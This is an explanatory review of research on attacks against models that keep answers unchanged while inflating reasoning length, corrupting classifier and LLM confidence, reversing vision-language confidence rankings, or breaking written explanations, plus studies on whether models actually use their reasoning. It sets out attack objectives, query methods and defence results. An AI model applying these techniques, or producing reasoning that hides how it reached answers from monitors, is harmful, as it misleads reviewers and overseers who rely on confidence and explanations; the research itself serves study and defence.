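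Extra tokens alone don't prove bad intent, since a harmless document may contain a hard problem. If the evaluator can read the reasoning, checking what it is about helps distinguish an attack from ordinary overthinking, in which the model mostly rechecks its work on the user's question. OverThink makes the model write pages of reasoning about a different problem.

Truncation can help here as well. Suppose the model needs 285 tokens for the user's question and writes 7,150 under attack. If a forced answer is already correct after 285 tokens, 96% of the reasoning came after the model could answer correctly. But if a decoy controls the wording of the answer, the forced answer may not match the final one until later, and Min and colleagues' measure would then count the work on the decoy as necessary. Checking the forced answer against the known correct answer avoids this, but it requires questions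 with known answers and a model that can continue from partial reasoning. Services that hide the reasoning usually don't let users continue from partial reasoning, so an outside tester has only token counts and response times.

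## How can an attack corrupt a model's confidence and leave its answers alone?

The attacks described so far make a model take longer or use more computation to produce an answer. Others leave time and computation unchanged but alter the model's confidence, which for a classifier is the probability it gives to the class it chooses. An attacker can change that probability a lot without changing the answer, as long as the chosen class remains the most probable.

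### Calibration and ranking

When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence:

expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) · | accuracy(b) − confidence(b) |

The sum runs over the groups b, n_b is the number of predictions in a group, and N is the total number. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

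| Group | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More confident | 60 | 95% | 54 | 90% | 5 points |
| Less confident | 40 | 60% | 28 | 70% | 10 points |

The error is 0.6 · 0.05 + 0.4 · 0.10 = 0.07.

This model is right 82% of the time, so if it reported 82% confidence for every answer, its error would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone find the wrong answers. To be useful for that, confidence must be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for a useless one, and 0 if every wrong answer ranks above every right one. In the example, it is 0.66 if answers in the same group count as tied.

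### What depends on confidence

Many systems use confidence to decide what happens to an answer. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, collect examples from medicine, law and security. A diagnostic model can abstain when it is unsure and leave the case to a doctor. Software that looks for legal violations passes only its high-confidence findings to the next stage. Staff at child-protection hotlines see a score for how likely a child is to come to harm, and weigh it with other information when they decide which reports to follow up. (Early-exit networks depend on confidence too.)

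An attack that lowers a model's confidence in right answers can therefore flood human reviewers with cases that didn't need them. One that raises its confidence in wrong answers can keep errors from reaching the reviewers, or keep a car from treating a misread stop sign as doubtful. Obadinma and colleagues also review user studies in which a few confidently wrong answers were enough to damage people's trust in a system, and the trust was slow to return.

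### One idea, four attacks

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) introduced the basic idea in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*. An image classifier divides all possible pictures into regions, one for each class, and it is usually less confident near a boundary. Their attack moves correctly classified pictures towards a boundary and misclassified ones away from it, but no picture crosses, so every label stays the same. The classifier becomes less confident in its right answers and more confident in its wrong ones.

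Obadinma and colleagues developed this into four calibration attacks. Two are basic. If k is the class the model chose for the clean picture and p(j) is its probability for class j on the altered one:

underconfidence: minimise p(k) − (highest p(j) among the other classes)

overconfidence: minimise 1 − p(k)

Both are subject to the condition that k remains the predicted class. The other two attacks combine them:

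- The maximum miscalibration attack makes the model underconfident where it is right and overconfident where it is wrong. The attacker must know the correct labels.
- The random confidence attack picks a random target for each picture and moves the confidence up or down towards it. The results look less extreme, but they carry little information about which answers are right.

The black-box version tries random changes to the picture and sends each result to the model. It keeps a change only if the objective improves and the predicted class stays the same, so the attack cannot alter the model's accuracy. The attacker needs to see the model's probabilities but not its weights. Each colour value may move by up to 5% of its range, or about 13 steps out of 255. The RobustBench rule for CIFAR-10 allows 8. A white-box version uses the network's gradients to find the changes faster.

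### The worst possible error

The maximum miscalibration attack has an upper limit, which depends on the classifier's accuracy q and its number of classes K.

1. The K probabilities add up to one, so the largest is at least 1/K. Confidence in a right answer can't fall below that. A group of right answers has an accuracy of 1, so its gap is at most 1 − 1/K.
2. Confidence in a wrong answer can rise to 1. A group of wrong answers has an accuracy of 0, so its gap is at most 1.
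3. Mixing right and wrong answers in one group can only make their gaps cancel, so the error is largest when they are in separate groups. Right answers make up a share q of the total and wrong answers 1 − q.

maximum error = q · (1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) · 1 = 1 − q/K

Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 pictures into ten classes and gets 900 right. The upper limit on its calibration error is 1 − 0.9/10 = 0.91. At that limit, its confidence is just over 10% in the 900 right answers and 100% in the 100 wrong ones. If a rule refers every answer with confidence below 80% to a person, that person receives all 900 right answers, and the system accepts only the 100 wrong ones on its own. An accuracy test still gives 90%.

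Before the attack, the same rule might have referred 150 answers, including 70 of the 100 wrong ones. If the reviewer corrected those 70 errors, 97% of the final decisions would have been right. Under the attack, the reviewer checks six times as many answers and finds nothing to correct, so 90% of the final decisions are right, the same as with no review.

### Measured damage

Obadinma and colleagues tested two kinds of image classifier, ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer (ViT), on two datasets of object pictures and one of German traffic signs. They attacked 500 test pictures from each with the black-box method, using at most 1,000 steps per picture. The last five columns give the expected calibration error.

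| Pictures | Network | Accuracy, with or without attack | No attack | Under-confidence | Over-confidence | Maximum mis-calibration | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 | 0.558 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT | 93.5% | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 | 0.549 |
| Caltech-101 | ResNet-50 | 96.6% | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.397 | 0.344 |
| Caltech-101 | ViT | 96.1% | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.081 | 0.415 | 0.364 |
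| Traffic signs | ResNet-50 | 97.2% | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 | 0.399 |
| Traffic signs | ViT | 94.7% | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.519 | 0.454 |

The damage is large but well short of the theoretical limit, which is about 0.99 for CIFAR-100 because it has 100 classes. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the difference to the limited number of steps. The objective probably matters too, because the underconfidence attack stops when the top two classes are almost tied, which can happen at nearly 50% each, far above the minimum of 1%. If every right answer stopped at 50% and every wrong one reached 100%, the error would be 1 − q/2, where q is the fraction of right answers. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 that is 0.56, close to the measured 0.61.

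The overconfidence attack lowered the expected calibration error in four of the six tests. ViT was right on 93.5% of the CIFAR-100 pictures but had an average confidence of 88.2%, so raising its confidence to 97.4% brought it closer to its accuracy. The attack can still do harm, because it also raises confidence in wrong answers, and a referral rule then misses more of them. The calibration error can miss this harm because it averages over all answers, most of which are right.

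Lowering confidence is also easier than raising it. For CIFAR-100 pictures on which ViT was about 90% confident, the attack needed an average of 20 queries to lower the confidence by ten points and 884 to raise it by a similar amount.

Tools that detect manipulated pictures performed poorly against these attacks. SpectralDefense, for example, distinguished clean CIFAR-100 pictures from attacked ones with 98% accuracy when the attack was an ordinary one that changes the model's label. Its accuracy fell to 65.5% for the underconfidence attack and 50.5% for the overconfidence attack, about as good as guessing.

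### Recalibration and adversarial training

Developers often correct confidence after training. Temperature scaling, the simplest method, divides all of a network's scores by one number, chosen to give the best fit on clean data, before turning them into probabilities. A second method, splines, fits a smooth curve instead. Obadinma and colleagues tested these and several other defences against the maximum miscalibration attack. The table gives ResNet-50's calibration errors before and after the attack.

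| Defence | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 error | Caltech-101 error | Traffic signs error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 → 0.606 | 0.035 → 0.397 | 0.019 → 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 → 0.643 | 0.014 → 0.347 | 0.019 → 0.396 |
| Splines | 87.6% | 0.020 → 0.681 | 0.019 → 0.104 | 0.018 → 0.129 |
| Adversarial training, label-changing attacks | 79.0% | 0.035 → 0.431 | 0.038 → 0.079 | 0.017 → 0.160 |
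| Adversarial training, calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 → 0.504 | 0.017 → 0.264 | 0.020 → 0.324 |
| Misleading the attacker's queries | 88.0% | 0.038 → 0.225 | 0.061 → 0.100 | 0.023 → 0.071 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 → 0.218 | 0.026 → 0.065 | 0.019 → 0.097 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on clean CIFAR-100 pictures but did not protect against attacks on that dataset. Adversarial training helped more, but it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by nine points. Training on calibration attacks worked less well than training on ordinary attacks. Three heavily defended models from the RobustBench leaderboard had calibration errors of 0.21 to 0.25 under attack. However, they were already poorly calibrated before the attack, with errors of 0.14 to 0.19, and they classified only 62% to 69% of the pictures correctly.

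Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed for this purpose, has the lowest calibration error under attack on two of the three collections. It moves low confidence scores into a higher and narrower range, on the assumption that a good classifier is usually right. This lowers the error but seems to keep the answers in the same order of confidence. In the example with 1,000 pictures, raising confidence in the 900 right answers from 10% to 90% would reduce the error from 0.91 to 0.19, but the 100 wrong answers would still be at 100%, above all the right ones. Any correction that preserves the order has this weakness, and a measure of calibration alone can't reveal it.

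### Confidence stated in words

Chatbot users usually see no probabilities, but they can ask the model how sure it is. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) studies attacks that try to lower the confidence percentage a model gives with its answer. The attacks need only black-box access. Some make small changes to the question, such as typos, synonyms, and swapped or missing words, and reject versions that change the meaning too much. Others add a trigger phrase to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

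Most of these attacks also change the model's answers. Obadinma and Zhu tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 on medical questions, common misconceptions and yes-or-no reasoning problems, using four ways of asking the models how confident they were. The attack that substitutes, swaps and removes words lowered average confidence by 7.6 percentage points, but it also changed 42% of the originally correct answers and 74% of the originally incorrect ones.

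They then repeated this attack with the answers held fixed, rejecting any change to the question that altered the chosen option:

| Model | Average drop, answers free to change | Average drop, answers fixed | Questions affected, answers fixed | Average drop on affected questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.2 points | 9.2 points | 38.5% | 26.4 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 points | 5.0 points | 39.5% | 10.5 points |

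The attack lowered confidence almost as much when it had to keep the answers fixed, so the drop is not just a side effect of changed answers. Its size depends heavily on how the user asks for the confidence rating. GPT-3.5's confidence fell only from 94.3% to 93.8% on the misconception questions, where it gave an answer and a percentage straight away, but from 84.0% to 65.6% on the yes-or-no problems, where it rated each step of its reasoning.

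These drops are much smaller than the ones in image classifiers, partly because a model's stated confidence barely depends on the question. When Obadinma and Zhu removed words from the questions in order of importance, average confidence changed by less than 15%, even with most of the question gone. In most tests of Llama-3-8B, the stated percentages had little or no correlation with the model's token probabilities, even before the attack.

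It is also less clear that the attacks make stated confidence less reliable. In tests on larger models, where answers could change, the calibration error rose in 16 of 24 cases for GPT-4o but only 10 of 24 for Llama-3-70B. The attacks only lower confidence, which can improve calibration because both models tend to be overconfident. If the attacks lowered confidence equally for right and wrong answers, the ranking of answers by confidence would stay the same, but the fixed-answer test results don't show whether it did.

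Trigger phrases had mixed results. One kind, written in ordinary sentences, lowered GPT-3.5's confidence by an average of 6.7 points and changed only 6.5% of its right answers, though it changed 26% of the wrong ones. Random words about confidence, used as a control, lowered the model's confidence by 0.8 points. Paraphrasing the prompt was a poor defence because it often changed the model's confidence substantially even when the prompt contained no trigger.

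### Reversing the ranking in vision-language models

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, August 2026) gives the strongest evidence that a model's confidence can change while its answers stay the same. The researchers attacked models that answer questions about pictures. With white-box access, they changed each colour value in a picture by at most 8 steps out of 255. They then had the model generate its whole answer again and accepted the altered picture only if the new answer matched the old one byte for byte. They excluded the items that failed this check, at most 1.3% in any test.

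For each combination of model and benchmark, the researchers used 1,000 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly. They searched for the lowest and highest confidence they could produce on each question. To find the worst case, they assumed an attacker who knows which answers are right and gives right answers the lowest confidence and wrong answers the highest.

The table gives the median AUROC, before and after the attack, over seven ways of reading confidence. One uses the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Two are probes, simple classifiers trained to predict from the model's hidden states whether the answer is right. Two measure how stable the answer is when the model's internal computation is disturbed, and the last two combine several signals.

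| Model | GQA | VQAv2 | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.797 → 0.016 | 0.724 → 0.015 | 0.779 → 0.000 |
| Molmo2-4B | 0.780 → 0.009 | 0.787 → 0.039 | 0.795 → 0.000 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.828 → 0.007 | 0.758 → 0.020 | 0.745 → 0.000 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.745 → 0.060 | 0.774 → 0.086 | 0.733 → 0.008 |

The attack reversed the ranking almost completely without changing a single character of any accepted answer. Of the 84 combinations of model, benchmark and readout, 83 scored below chance after the attack. The exception, one of the combined readouts for Molmo2-4B on POPE, scored 0.520, which may be no better than chance.

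Khanmohammadi and colleagues explain the exception by splitting AUROC into two parts:

AUROC = w · A(same) + (1 − w) · A(different)

Each comparison pairs a right answer with a wrong one. In a fraction w of the pairs, the two answers have identical text, such as "yes" to two different questions. A(same) is the AUROC on those pairs, and A(different) is the AUROC on the rest. When the answers are identical, the right one can't be identified from the text, so the attack only has to reverse the order of the two scores. On POPE, about half of the pairs were identical for both InternVL and Molmo. InternVL's possible scores overlapped in 99.8% of those identical pairs, and its A(same) fell to 0.002. Molmo was the exception, as its possible scores overlapped in only 35.9% of the identical pairs and its A(same) stayed at 0.567.

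A real attacker may not know which answers are right, so the researchers also tried an attack that uses only the model's original confidence, lowering high scores and raising low ones. AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46 in all twelve tests. This is less extreme than an attack that uses the right answers, because the original confidence is an imperfect guide to them. For example, exactly reversing a ranking with an AUROC of 0.8 gives 0.2. The researchers tested this attack on only the two of seven readouts for which they had separate calibration data.

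The researchers built a rule that accepted 10% of the wrong answers on clean pictures. An attack designed against the token probabilities made the rule accept up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. With InternVL on POPE, the accuracy of accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%. These figures come from the balanced set, in which half of the answers are wrong. After adjusting for how often each model is normally wrong, the rule was worse than accepting every answer in 8 of the 12 tests. When the attack targeted the rule directly, the rule was worse in all 12.

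### Robust probes that know less

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried the obvious defence, training probes on attacked pictures, with different penalties for letting the probe's score move. For Gemma on POPE, a light penalty gave an AUROC of 0.865 on clean pictures and 0.061 under attack. The heaviest useful penalty raised the AUROC under attack to 0.385, still below chance, and lowered it on clean pictures to 0.629.

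The researchers decided in advance that a successful probe had to score above 0.55 under attack and, on clean pictures, do better than a guess based only on the text of the answer. No probe met both conditions. The closest, for LLaVA on POPE, scored 0.755 on clean pictures and 0.536 under attack.

The probe reads hidden states that it cannot change. To become more stable, it has to ignore the parts of the hidden state that the attack can move, and those parts also hold much of the information about whether the answer is right. Retraining the part of the model that processes pictures might avoid this trade-off, but the researchers didn't test that. (How far probes can be trusted without an attacker is a wider question.)

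Long answers gave a more mixed result. The researchers prompted three of the models to explain their reasoning, which produced answers with a median of 77 to 97 tokens, and used Molmo's usual answers of about 25 tokens. Only about 3% of the attack's steps kept a 90-token answer identical. The two probes still fell below chance on Gemma and Molmo, to between 0.38 and 0.43, but stayed between 0.58 and 0.62 on InternVL and LLaVA. Confidence based on token probabilities collapsed on all four models. None of the properties the researchers examined, including model size and answer length, explains why the probes stayed above chance on two of them.

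A second, independently trained model can also check the answers. Its average AUROC over twelve pairs of models was 0.655 on clean pictures and 0.571 on pictures altered to attack the first model. AUROC fell to 0.480 when the attacker could query the checker and see its scores, and to 0.287 when the attacker had white-box access to it. A separate checker helps as long as the attacker can't query it or access its internals.

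Several conditions limit the threat. The attacker needs the model's weights and control of the picture, and must prepare each picture separately. The changes don't carry over well to other models, and close inspection reveals some of them. Saving the pictures as medium-quality JPEGs shrank the range over which the attacker could move the model's confidence by a quarter to two thirds. The researchers didn't attack methods that estimate confidence by asking a model several times and comparing the answers.

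### Aren't probabilities outputs too?

These attacks change an image classifier's output, because a probability is as much an output as a label. A tester who records the probabilities on attacked pictures can see the damage immediately, but a test that scores only the answer discards this evidence. Similarly, when a model writes its confidence as a percentage, a program that extracts only the chosen letter discards that percentage.

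Outside testers often can't get a model's probabilities. Obadinma and Zhu note that many leading language models give no direct access to them, which is one reason people ask models to state their confidence in words. Withholding probabilities blocks the black-box attack on image classifiers, which needs them to guide its search, but it also prevents customers from checking calibration themselves.

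The objection is weaker for probes, because their scores come from hidden states and never appear in the model's output. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested how much the attack relies on changes in the probabilities by limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence to 0.2 at every token of the answer, far less than Mistletoe allowed. For one of the probes, 62% of the reversal remained on average, and its AUROC stayed below chance in all twelve tests. With a limit of 0.05, 36% remained.

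A divergence of 0.2 is small, but a tester with the full probabilities and a clean copy of the picture might notice it on three of the four models. On those three, it was 22 to 68 times as large as the change caused by altering pixels by a single brightness step. Tightening the limit to 0.05 moved the probe's ranking on these models back towards chance, but on Gemma, the fourth model, 83% to 93% of the reversal remained. Gemma's probabilities vary so much with tiny changes to a picture that 0.2 is within their normal variation, so even a tester who compared the full probabilities would have had trouble telling the attack from harmless noise.

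## Can an answer stay right while the reasoning given for it breaks?

OverThink makes a model's reasoning longer, while other attacks make the reasoning wrong or make it contradict the answer. This matters when people use an explanation to decide whether to trust an answer, as a regulator might when a bank's model refuses someone a loan.

Internal consistency here means that a model's answer agrees with the reasoning it gives. A model that answers 16 but calculates 18 in its explanation is inconsistent. The phrase can also mean agreement between layers, where a middle layer's hidden state points to the same answer as the final output. The layers can agree on 16 even when the written explanation arrives at 18. A tester can check the explanation by reading it, but needs access to the hidden states to compare layers.

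Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) point out in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* that a model's explanation can be consistent with its answer even if the model reached that answer in another way.

### Explanation maps for pictures

An image classifier writes no reasoning, but software can calculate an explanation map, which marks the parts of a picture that mattered most for the chosen label. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, changed these maps by retraining three standard classifiers:

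minimise (classification error) + λ · (distance from the map the attacker wants)

One version of the attack made the explanation map highlight the edge of the picture, wherever the object was. Another swapped the maps of two classes, so that the explanation for "African elephant" pointed to a fire engine. Accuracy fell by about two percentage points, though the share of predicted labels that changed may be larger.

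Heo and colleagues describe a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race and sex. The developer retrains the model so that its explanations no longer show these features, but doesn't remove the bias. When Heo and colleagues ran a test on income data, accuracy stayed essentially the same. A regulator without the original model would have nothing to compare the explanations with.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered the input image instead of the model. Barely visible changes to the image replaced its explanation map with one the researchers had chosen, while the classifier's output stayed about the same. In one case, the new map showed the words "this explanation was manipulated".

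### Answering first and explaining afterwards

Language models explain themselves in text. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, built a method called MATCHA, which looks for small changes to a question that spoil the explanation and leave the answer right. The model sees six or eight worked examples, commits to an answer, and only then explains it. The attack starts from questions that the model originally answers correctly, and its objective has two parts:

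maximise L(explanation) − λ · L(answer)

Each L is a cross-entropy that compares the model's token probabilities on the altered question with those on the original. The first part rewards changes in the explanation, and the second penalises changes in the answer. The weight λ adjusts for the different lengths of the explanation and the answer, so each token counts about equally.

This objective rewards an explanation for differing from the original, so a correct explanation in new words would also raise the score. Jiang and colleagues therefore use GPT-3.5 to compare each new explanation with the original and judge whether the new reasoning is correct.

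The attack comes in two versions:

- The token version inserts random tokens into the question, about one for every five already there. It then uses the model's gradients to find the inserted tokens with the most influence and replace them. A second language model rejects replacements that change the question's meaning.
- The embedding version leaves the text alone. It slightly shifts the lists of numbers into which the model converts the question's tokens before the first layer. Someone who can only send text can't do this.

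### The balloon problem

The paper's opening example is a word problem given to DeepSeek-R1-7B. Joan has 9 blue balloons, Sally has 5 and Jessica has 2, and the question is how many they have in total. For the original question, the model's output gives the answer 16 and the explanation 9 + 5 + 2 = 16.

The altered question contains several stray fragments, including a Chinese word and a meaningless string just before "and Jessica". The model again answers 16, but its explanation counts the meaningless string as a fourth child with 2 balloons and calculates 9 + 5 + 2 + 2 = 18. It then writes "the answer given is 16, while my calculation shows 18" and starts to check the question again.

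An accuracy test would mark this response as correct. But a person could read the altered sentence as naming a fourth child, which would make 18 a fair count. The model also detected the contradiction, but it had already given its answer and could not change it.

### Broken explanations and changed answers

Each cell below gives two shares of the questions that the model originally answered correctly. The first is the attack's success rate, which is the share where the answer stays right but the grader rejects the explanation. The second, calculated from the paper's figures, is the share where the answer becomes wrong.

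| Model | Token version: one-step maths | Token version: multi-step maths | Token version: yes-or-no questions | Embedding version: one-step maths | Embedding version: multi-step maths | Embedding version: yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.2% / 20.9% | 14.7% / 46.3% | 16.2% / 23.5% | 5.1% / 70.0% | 10.8% / 47.4% | 29.7% / 49.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.6% / 40.1% | 17.9% / 59.6% | 14.1% / 26.8% | 0.0% / 11.7% | 18.5% / 17.9% | 2.8% / 17.5% |
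| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% / 53.0% | 12.3% / 73.9% | 13.4% / 23.4% | 2.2% / 27.2% | 13.1% / 32.3% | 2.1% / 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% / 41.9% | 4.0% / 57.5% | 4.9% / 27.2% | 0.5% / 97.6% | 1.8% / 51.4% | 24.0% / 57.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 5.2% / 40.0% | 9.1% / 62.6% | 18.9% / 37.7% | 6.1% / 73.3% | 6.4% / 34.3% | 33.1% / 56.9% |

In 29 of the 30 tests, MATCHA made the answer wrong more often than it broke only the explanation. It finds some changes that break the explanation and leave the answer right, but most of its visible effect is wrong answers, which an accuracy test would catch.

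The three highest success rates, between 24% and 33%, need particular care because they come from the embedding version on yes-or-no questions. There, the models kept the right answer only 42% to 51% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. In one published example, Llama's explanation of why Woody Allen doesn't await the Second Coming turns into endless repetition of "is a joke". The answer, "no", is still right, but that is little evidence of how robust it is.

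The results on multi-step maths come from few questions. Before the attack, the models had solved only 10% to 25% of these problems when answering without working anything out first, so Zephyr's success rate of 12.3% represents about 16 questions.

The search also adds less than the method's design suggests. On multi-step maths with Llama, the full method succeeded 14.7% of the time, compared with 10.0% for random tokens alone. Without the part of the objective that is meant to protect the answer, the success rate was 13.0%. The answer became wrong on 45.5% of questions without that part and 46.3% with it, so that part offered no measurable protection.

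Jiang and colleagues sent the successful token-version questions to two closed models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and called the transfer rates "non-trivial". Questions prepared on Qwen transferred especially well to GPT-4o in both kinds of maths, but Qwen's success rates imply that there were only about 9 such questions of one kind and 13 of the other. Yes-or-no questions transferred much better to GPT-3.5 than to GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 was also the grader, so it graded its own explanations when it was the model being tested.

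### What the order of writing decides

Jiang and colleagues ask whether correct answers often come with explanations that had no part in producing them. Their set-up guarantees this, because the model gives its answer before its explanation. A language model writes from left to right, so the explanation can't have caused the answer.

The study had models answer before giving their reasoning because damage to reasoning that comes first often spreads to the answer, which would make the two hard to study separately. That is sensible, but it limits the result to models that answer first and justify the answer afterwards. It doesn't show that a model which reasons before answering ignores its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-7B normally reasons first, but here it also had to answer first, within a limit of 256 tokens.

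The paper's abstract calls the changes imperceptible. That fits the embedding version, which changes no text, but in the token version readers will see the foreign words and scraps of program code. The paper acknowledges that these may slightly affect the meaning. Human reviewers checked 50 altered questions from each dataset and found the meaning intact in 98% of the one-step problems, 94% of the multi-step problems and 88% of the yes-or-no questions.

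Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the grader is another weak point. Human reviewers agreed with it on 74% of explanations for one-step maths, 88% for multi-step maths and 78% for yes-or-no questions. The 26% disagreement rate for one-step maths exceeds the attack's highest success rate there, which was 10.2%.

Grading errors can push the success rate either way. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) cites evidence that model graders tend to confirm the final answer instead of checking the steps, which would hide some broken explanations. The paper tests for this by damaging the reasoning in copies of 720 solutions while leaving the final answers correct. MATCHA's grading instructions can cause the opposite error, because they tell the grader to reject a correct explanation if it runs on into meaningless counting.

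Two of the eleven successes printed in the MATCHA paper's appendix don't have the right answer. In one, a dog owner gives away 7 puppies and has 5 left. The model answers 15, then correctly calculates 12 several times in its explanation. This is the opposite of what the attack is meant to do, which is to keep the answer right while breaking the explanation.

### Corrupting the reasoning and watching the answer

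Researchers can test whether a model uses its reasoning by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. They usually take part of a worked solution, put an error into one step, and let the model continue.

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, did this with 13 models and 100 school maths problems. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Accuracy after a correct partial solution | Accuracy after one with a wrong equation |
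|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

The models' written continuations differed. GPT-4o-mini received the false sum 42 + 14 = 54, halved 54 as the problem required, and answered 27 instead of 28. Gemini 3 Flash received a draft stating that someone had $89, called this a typo, and continued with the correct $33. Mistral Large recalculated the $33 without identifying the wrong number. These partial solutions came from the test set, so the experiment shows how a model handles someone else's draft. It may handle its own reasoning differently.

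Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used reasoning that the models had written themselves. They took questions a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The results below are for Gemma-2-9B.

| Test | Normal accuracy | Right answer, error ignored | Right answer, error corrected in the text | Wrong answer |
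|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The error led to a wrong answer more often on harder tests. When the only errors were wrong numbers, 3.9% of answers were wrong on school maths, compared with 64.5% on the arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard.

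The automatic scoring overstated the effect on the hard test because it marked some right answers as wrong. In a random sample, human reviewers found that 24% of the answers were wrong, compared with 44% under the original labels. The hard test still had the highest rate, followed by general knowledge at 15% and school maths at 0%. Gemma therefore seems to rely on its written reasoning much more for hard problems than for easy ones.

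### Two readings of an unchanged answer

When a model gives the same answer after someone corrupts its reasoning, it may have noticed the error and worked around it, or it may have reached the answer without using the written reasoning at all. Working around errors is a useful skill. But if the model didn't use the written reasoning, people who monitor that reasoning are watching text that has little to do with the answer. As Jia and Mu point out, errors in that text then cause false alarms, and reasoning that looks sound may hide a shortcut that nobody is monitoring.

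Readers can tell from the text whether the model corrected the error or ignored it only if the model mentions the error. If it continues with the right number and no comment, it may have corrected the error silently or never used the step. Jia and Mu had a language model sort 15,336 right-answer continuations under four sets of instructions. The share classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the instructions. Two human reviewers agreed most with the instructions that gave the highest figure, so open corrections are probably rare, but the reviewers could not see silent corrections either.

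Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, argue that silent correction is common. They placed an arithmetic error at the start of the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models. In 55% to 78% of school maths problems, the models reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but then gave the right answer. In one case, the reasoning ended at $20, but the model gave the correct answer of $18. The models openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases.

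Phan and colleagues tested two other explanations. To check whether the models had memorised the answers, they wrote new problems. To check whether the models were ignoring the reasoning and solving the problem again, they hid the question in one test and, in another, made the answer begin with a phrase that refers back to the reasoning. The pattern remained in all three tests.

These checks make memorisation unlikely, but they don't rule out the model solving the problem from scratch. Reasoning often repeats the facts of the question, so a model can work from those facts even when the question is hidden. A required opening phrase doesn't force the model to use the reasoning that the phrase refers to.

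Recovery was also rare without planted errors. On unaltered school maths problems, the largest of the three models gave wrong reasoning and a wrong answer in 5.0% of cases, and wrong reasoning but a right answer in only 0.5%. Phan and colleagues conclude that, in normal operation, the models seldom use their ability to correct errors. A simpler explanation is that a model makes most of its natural mistakes on problems it can't solve, while errors were also planted in easy ones.

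Hidden states might help separate the two readings, but *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that a probe detected planted errors almost perfectly without predicting whether they would reach the answer.

A weak corruption can also leave an answer unchanged. Le and colleagues give the example of a reasoning step that calls bacon a vegetable instead of a meat, a large change in meaning that may not matter to the argument. They graded the corrupted steps in an existing collection and found that more than half were too weak to justify a new answer. A tester who expected every corruption to change the answer would wrongly conclude that the models ignore their reasoning.

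Weak corruptions don't fully explain why answers stay the same when the reasoning is corrupted. Llama-3-8B changed its answers to science questions after only 29% of the strongest corruptions of its reasoning, compared with 84% of equally strong changes to the question. The 29% is a rough estimate because the collection contains few strong corruptions.

### Training a model to use its reasoning

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to choose chess moves. The models' reasoning lists several moves, estimates the chance of winning after each, and ends with a choice. A chess engine provides reliable values to compare with these estimates.

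The researchers started with the same initial training and then continued in two ways. Outcome-only training rewarded a good final move. Process supervision also rewarded making accurate statements in the reasoning and choosing the move with the highest estimate.

| Model and training | Best move found | Chosen move has the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, initial training only | 21.2% | 96.1% |
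| Qwen3-8B, outcome-only | 53.4% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, process supervision | 53.6% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, initial training only | 21.5% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, outcome-only | 54.1% | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, process supervision | 54.5% | 98.5% |

Both methods produced almost the same accuracy, but after outcome-only training, the Llama model contradicted its own estimates in nearly 70% of positions, although nobody had attacked it.

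Kim and colleagues then corrupted the estimates so that different moves ranked highest. This changed the final move in 93.6% of positions under process supervision and in 41.5% under outcome-only training. When they instead replaced the move named in the conclusion, the final move changed in 83.6% and 57.8% of positions, respectively.

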